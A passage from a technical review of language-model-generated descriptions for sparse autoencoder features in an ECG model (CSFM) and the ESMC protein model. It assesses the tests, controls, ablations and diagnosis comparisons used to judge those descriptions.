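### Testing the descriptions on new recordings

To test a description, Duan and colleagues gave it to the same language model together with pieces of signal from held-out recordings. These pieces came from places where the feature was strongly active, moderately active or weakly active, and they had no red marks or activation values. The model scored each piece for how active the feature should be. The result for each feature is the Spearman correlation between these scores and the real activations, which compares only their order. For $n$ pieces without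 ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of piece $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose six pieces rank 1 to 6 by real activation, and the model ranks them 3, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 4. The model separates the three strongest pieces from the three weakest but misorders the pieces within each group, so $\rho$ is 0.66.

Duan and colleagues ran this test on a random sample of 1,000 of the 2,991 features. The median correlation was 0.65. It was above 0.3 for 92% of features and zero or negative for 2%. A typical description therefore separates strong activations from weak ones fairly well but doesn't predict their exact order.

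This is a describe-and-predict test on a signal with no text of its own, and because the sample was random, the result represents the features that passed the filter. The score of any single feature is less certain. If a test used 12 pieces, for example, correlations for an unrelated description would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.30.

As a control, Duan and colleagues used some descriptions to predict the activations of a different kind of feature. The correlations were close to zero, so the language model cannot guess the activations without a relevant description. But this control was fairly easy to pass. A description that named only the right lead and beat phase might also pass, because an unrelated feature usually differs in both.

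Two of the paper's examples suggest a harder control. Features 1576 and 7800 are both named "aVR pre-QRS notch", with correlations of 0.68 and 0.54 respectively. The longer description of feature 1576 mentions a subtle notch or bump, and that of feature 7800 mentions a brief negative dip. The control would test whether the description of one feature predicts the other as accurately as it predicts its own. If it does, the language model has identified the region where both features are active but not the difference between them.

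Predicting the activations from the program's name alone would be an even more useful baseline, because it would show how much of the 0.65 comes from the language model. Duan and colleagues do not report this comparison. The naming rules cover 12 leads and eight beat phases, which gives 96 names for features confined to one lead. If all 2,991 features had such a name, about 31 would share each one on average, so the program cannot distinguish most features without a description of their shape.

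### Descriptions compared with diagnoses

Duan and colleagues also matched the same dictionary to 16 diagnoses, which they found by searching for keywords in the reports that the recording machines produce. The diagnoses are therefore mostly automated interpretations. For some of them, the table gives the AUROC of the best single feature, the best of the model's 768 original dimensions, and a classifier that uses all the features.

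| Diagnosis | Best feature | Best original dimension | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow normal rhythm | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.991 |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.979 | 0.891 | 0.990 |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.969 | 0.797 | 0.988 |
| Premature ventricular beats | 0.904 | 0.805 | 0.946 |
| Low QRS voltage | 0.712 | 0.654 | 0.874 |
| Thickened left ventricle | 0.684 | 0.631 | 0.875 |
| Mean of all 16 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

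Choosing the best features on the test recordings accounts for little of the gap between 0.88 and 0.78. With about 15,000 test recordings, and premature ventricular beats in roughly 4% of them, the best of 8,192 features unrelated to those beats would reach only about 0.55 by chance.

The two diagnoses with the lowest scores both depend on the height of the waves. A thickened left ventricle often produces unusually tall waves, and low voltage means unusually small ones. CSFM z-scores each lead, so no feature can respond directly to absolute height. The classifier reaches about 0.87 for both, presumably by using other changes that accompany these diagnoses.

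The features' advantage over original dimensions is less certain than the table suggests, because *ECG-InterpBench* found that original dimensions did better for clinical measurements in all six models, including CSFM. Duan and colleagues used the same public collection, PTB-XL, and found that the best feature outperformed the original dimensions in all five groups of measurements. The two studies trained different dictionaries and chose features differently, and it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

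Although 46% of the dictionary's live features were eligible for a description, only 459 (about 7%) align selectively with one diagnosis. Many of the others respond to a small part of the beat in one lead, for which there is no diagnosis.

Sometimes, though, the diagnosis is the better label. Feature 3082 separates people with a slow normal rhythm from others, with an AUROC of 0.98. It is active on the flat stretches between beats but not during the beats. A describer given short pieces of signal might well write "flat baseline in lead II", but the feature seems to depend on how long the baseline lasts. The 12-lead image could reveal this, since it shows more of the recording. For such features, a researcher needs one label for where the feature is active and another for the condition that makes it active.

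### What the ablations add

Duan and colleagues also tested whether removing a feature changes a prediction. Using the last layer's average activity, they trained linear predictors of left bundle branch block, a wide QRS complex, age, and death within a year. For each target, they picked the feature that contributed most to the prediction, reduced its activation to zero in steps, and averaged the change in the prediction over 80 recordings that the predictor had confidently classified as positive.

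| Target | Change in log-odds with the feature removed |
|---|---|
| Left bundle branch block | −0.62 |
| Wide QRS complex | −0.40 |
| Age | −0.36 |
| Death within a year | −0.27 |

Removing a random feature, matched for how often and how strongly it was active, left the predictions unchanged. Removing a "wrong" feature, which responds to an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, also had no effect. A change of −0.62 would lower a predicted probability of 90% to about 83%, so the chosen feature affects the prediction, but the prediction doesn't depend on it alone.

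Most of this pattern follows from how the features were selected. Let $u$ be the predictor's weights, $w_i$ the feature's direction and $\bar z_i$ its average activation. Removing feature $i$ changes the prediction by

$$\Delta \ell = -\,\bar z_i\,(u \cdot w_i)$$

if we ignore the scaling of the inputs. This is also the contribution that Duan and colleagues used to choose the feature, so a large drop was guaranteed. They chose the wrong feature to be at right angles to the predictor's weights, which makes $u \cdot w_i$ zero and guarantees no change. The random feature is the more informative control, and it shows that most features of similar strength contribute little.

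The experiment does not test the written descriptions either, because the researchers used the predictor's weights to choose which feature to remove. To test a label, a researcher could pick the feature described as a late notch in V1, which is typical of right bundle branch block, and check whether removing it lowers the prediction for that condition more than for the other 15. Removing the feature in an earlier layer would also show whether CSFM itself uses it, since a change in the last layer affects only the predictor that the researchers added.

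### GPT-5 labels for 16,384 protein features

While Duan and colleagues tested 1,000 descriptions, the research organisation Biohub labelled all 16,384 features in a dictionary for ESMC, a protein model with six billion parameters. In this dictionary, 64 features are active for each amino acid. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* lists many other dictionaries for the same family of models, but only this one has descriptions.

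A team of AI agents labelled each feature by connecting it to known biology in protein databases, according to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*. Yoo's slide presentation, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, describes the process in more detail. GPT-5 agents received the Swiss-Prot proteins that most activate a feature, along with their functional annotations and secondary structure (where the chain forms helices and sheets). The agents proposed a description, checked it against proteins they had not used to write it, and repeated the process with different splits of the data.

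The agents tested their labels, but Yoo gives no score for the final ones. The published table, *ESMC SAE Features*, has columns for each feature's summary, activation pattern, category, example proteins and frequency, but none for accuracy. Users therefore can't tell which labels predict activations well.

Some labels are much more specific than others. Feature 7 marks one position in coiled coils, where helices wind around each other in a pattern that repeats every seven amino acids. Its label predicts sharp activation peaks seven residues apart, which anyone with a coiled-coil sequence could check. The label for feature 9 combines collagen repeats, helices that cross membranes, and stretches rich in proline and glycine. Feature 9 is active in about 51 million of the 208 million proteins in the reference database, or 24%, and its strongest activation is less than half that of feature 7.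 The label may accurately list unrelated triggers, or the triggers may have something in common that the agents missed.

Full coverage is also less impressive because the agents labelled every feature, regardless of how well it could be described. At least one feature is active in practically every protein in the database, and Duan and colleagues would have excluded it as nearly constant.

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, used the labels to interpret predictions about 4,868 microbial enzymes. A simple classifier using the features identified the correct enzyme subclass, out of 161, for up to 85.6% of test proteins. The features that best distinguished each broad class had labels that made sense. For example, the best feature for hydrolases had a label about the active site of a well-known hydrolase family.

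This gives the labels some support, but the evidence isn't independent, because both the enzymes and the annotations that the agents read when writing the labels came from Swiss-Prot. The classifier's accuracy doesn't test the labels' wording, since it would be the same if every label were blank. Hu and colleagues warn that the labels may contain errors or oversimplifications, and recommend that experts review the most important ones.

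Other checks rely less on the language model's judgement. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) combines written descriptions with matches in more than 20 annotation sources and alignments of the protein structures around a feature's active positions. If those regions have the same three-dimensional shape in many proteins, the feature probably responds to something coherent, even if its description is wrong.

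### What the preparation step supplies

*CADENCE* shows that a language model can label features of a signal without hospital staff writing about each one. But the model works on a signal that a program has already divided into leads and beat phases, and that program relies on decades of cardiology. People had to establish that every beat has the same parts in the same order, name those parts, and build a reliable detector for the R peak. The ESMC agents depend even more on prior knowledge, because much of their evidence is what curators have written about similar proteins.

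The filter shows the limits of this knowledge. Duan and colleagues added the limit on diffuse features after a pilot in which nearly all the failed descriptions were of features spread over many leads. Excluding features that the method can't describe is reasonable, but it means the median of 0.65 applies only to features the method was likely to describe well. If the sample represents all 2,991 features, about 2,750 have a description that scores above 0.3, which is 42% of the live features and 34% of the dictionary.

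The excluded features may include important ones. A change in heart rhythm usually appears in all leads at once, and almost any feature that the naming program would call "global" exceeds the entropy limit. Describing such features would require different evidence, perhaps longer strips of signal and measurements of the intervals between beats. A rare disorder may activate a feature in fewer than 20 of the available recordings, a problem that more recordings would help solve.

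Most other signals have no equivalent of the R peak, but electricity load can at least be related to the time of day and the date. A program could report the hours and weekdays on which a feature is active, measure the slope and variance of the windows that activate it most strongly, and plot those windows next to inactive ones with the same slope at the same hour. A language model could probably use this evidence to write a useful label, although nobody has yet published such a test.

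Features of brain signals are harder to describe. Electrodes have standard positions, like the leads of a heart trace, and sleep recordings contain some named events. But a recording of someone awake and resting has no event that recurs every second in the same form, so a program can't use one to align the examples. It could align them to the moment of strongest activation instead. The language model could then identify any shape the examples share, but it would have no standard way to describe where in the signal that shape belongs.

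The channels from vibration sensors on a machine, or from measurements of a computer network, may mean something different at each site. Somebody who knows the equipment would have to decide what to measure before a language model could write useful labels. This takes far less time than labelling thousands of features by hand, because one program that produces the measurements and plots works for the whole dictionary and for any later dictionary trained on the same kind of signal. But the labels will miss any property that the program doesn't measure or plot.
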